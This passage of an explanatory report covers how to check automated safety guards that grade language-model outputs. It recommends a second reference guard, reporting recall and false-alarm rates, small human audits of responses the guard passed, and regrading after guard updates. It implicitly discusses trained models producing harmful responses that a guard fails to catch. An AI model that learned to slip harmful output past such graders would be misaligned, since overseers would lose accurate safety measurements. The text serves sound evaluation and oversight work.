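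| People labelling responses that the guard passed | Misses that all the automated graders share | Very rare harm, or a clear answer where people disagree |
| Repeating the tests after the guard changes | Errors that the change introduced | Errors that the old and new versions share |

Evaluating with a different guard is the easiest improvement, and developers have little reason not to make it. They should choose a guard with high recall on the kind of responses the trained model now writes, not just one from another company. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting a judge's scores also report its recall on unsafe responses, its false-alarm rate on safe responses to risky prompts, its precision, and how they counted disputed labels. For Qwen3Guard, the last item means stating whether they counted the Controversial label as unsafe.

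A second reference judge is useful mainly because it can disagree with the first, as happened in the WildGuard runs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a human audit whenever the second judge shows a significant rise, even if the first shows none. Such conflicts will be common, because their two judges agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.56 and 0.62).

A human audit is the only one of these checks that can find harm that every automated grader misses, and it should sample from the responses that the guard passed. Measuring how often a guard agrees with people across all responses can be misleading. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compares Llama Guard's safety labels with people's, and it also reports that a model resisted 100% of WildJailbreak's attacks after training. When harm is that rare, high overall agreement is weak evidence that a grader catches it.

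The audit can be small when the prompts are harmful. In the earlier example, the guard passed 9,800 responses, of which 14 were harmful if its recall had stayed high and 242 if it had fallen sharply. The guard's scores are identical in both cases. But someone who labelled a random 200 of those responses, which could take a few hours, would find at least three harmful ones 87% of the time if recall had fallen, and less than 1% of the time if it hadn't.

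This assumes the labels are accurate. If annotators wrongly marked 2% of harmless responses as harmful, they would report about four harmful responses in the first case as well. The poor agreement between annotators in the Jev audit suggests this is a realistic problem, so an audit needs clear rules and at least two annotators per response.

Changing the guard can alter a safety score even when the model stays the same. Two versions of Jev agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, so they disagreed on up to 1.8%, which is nearly as large as the 2% unsafe rate in the example. A developer should therefore keep the old responses and regrade them with the new version before comparing models. If the guard also supplies the reward, Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the training runs and the tests on labelled data after an update, and adding a new human audit if a different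 guard replaces it.
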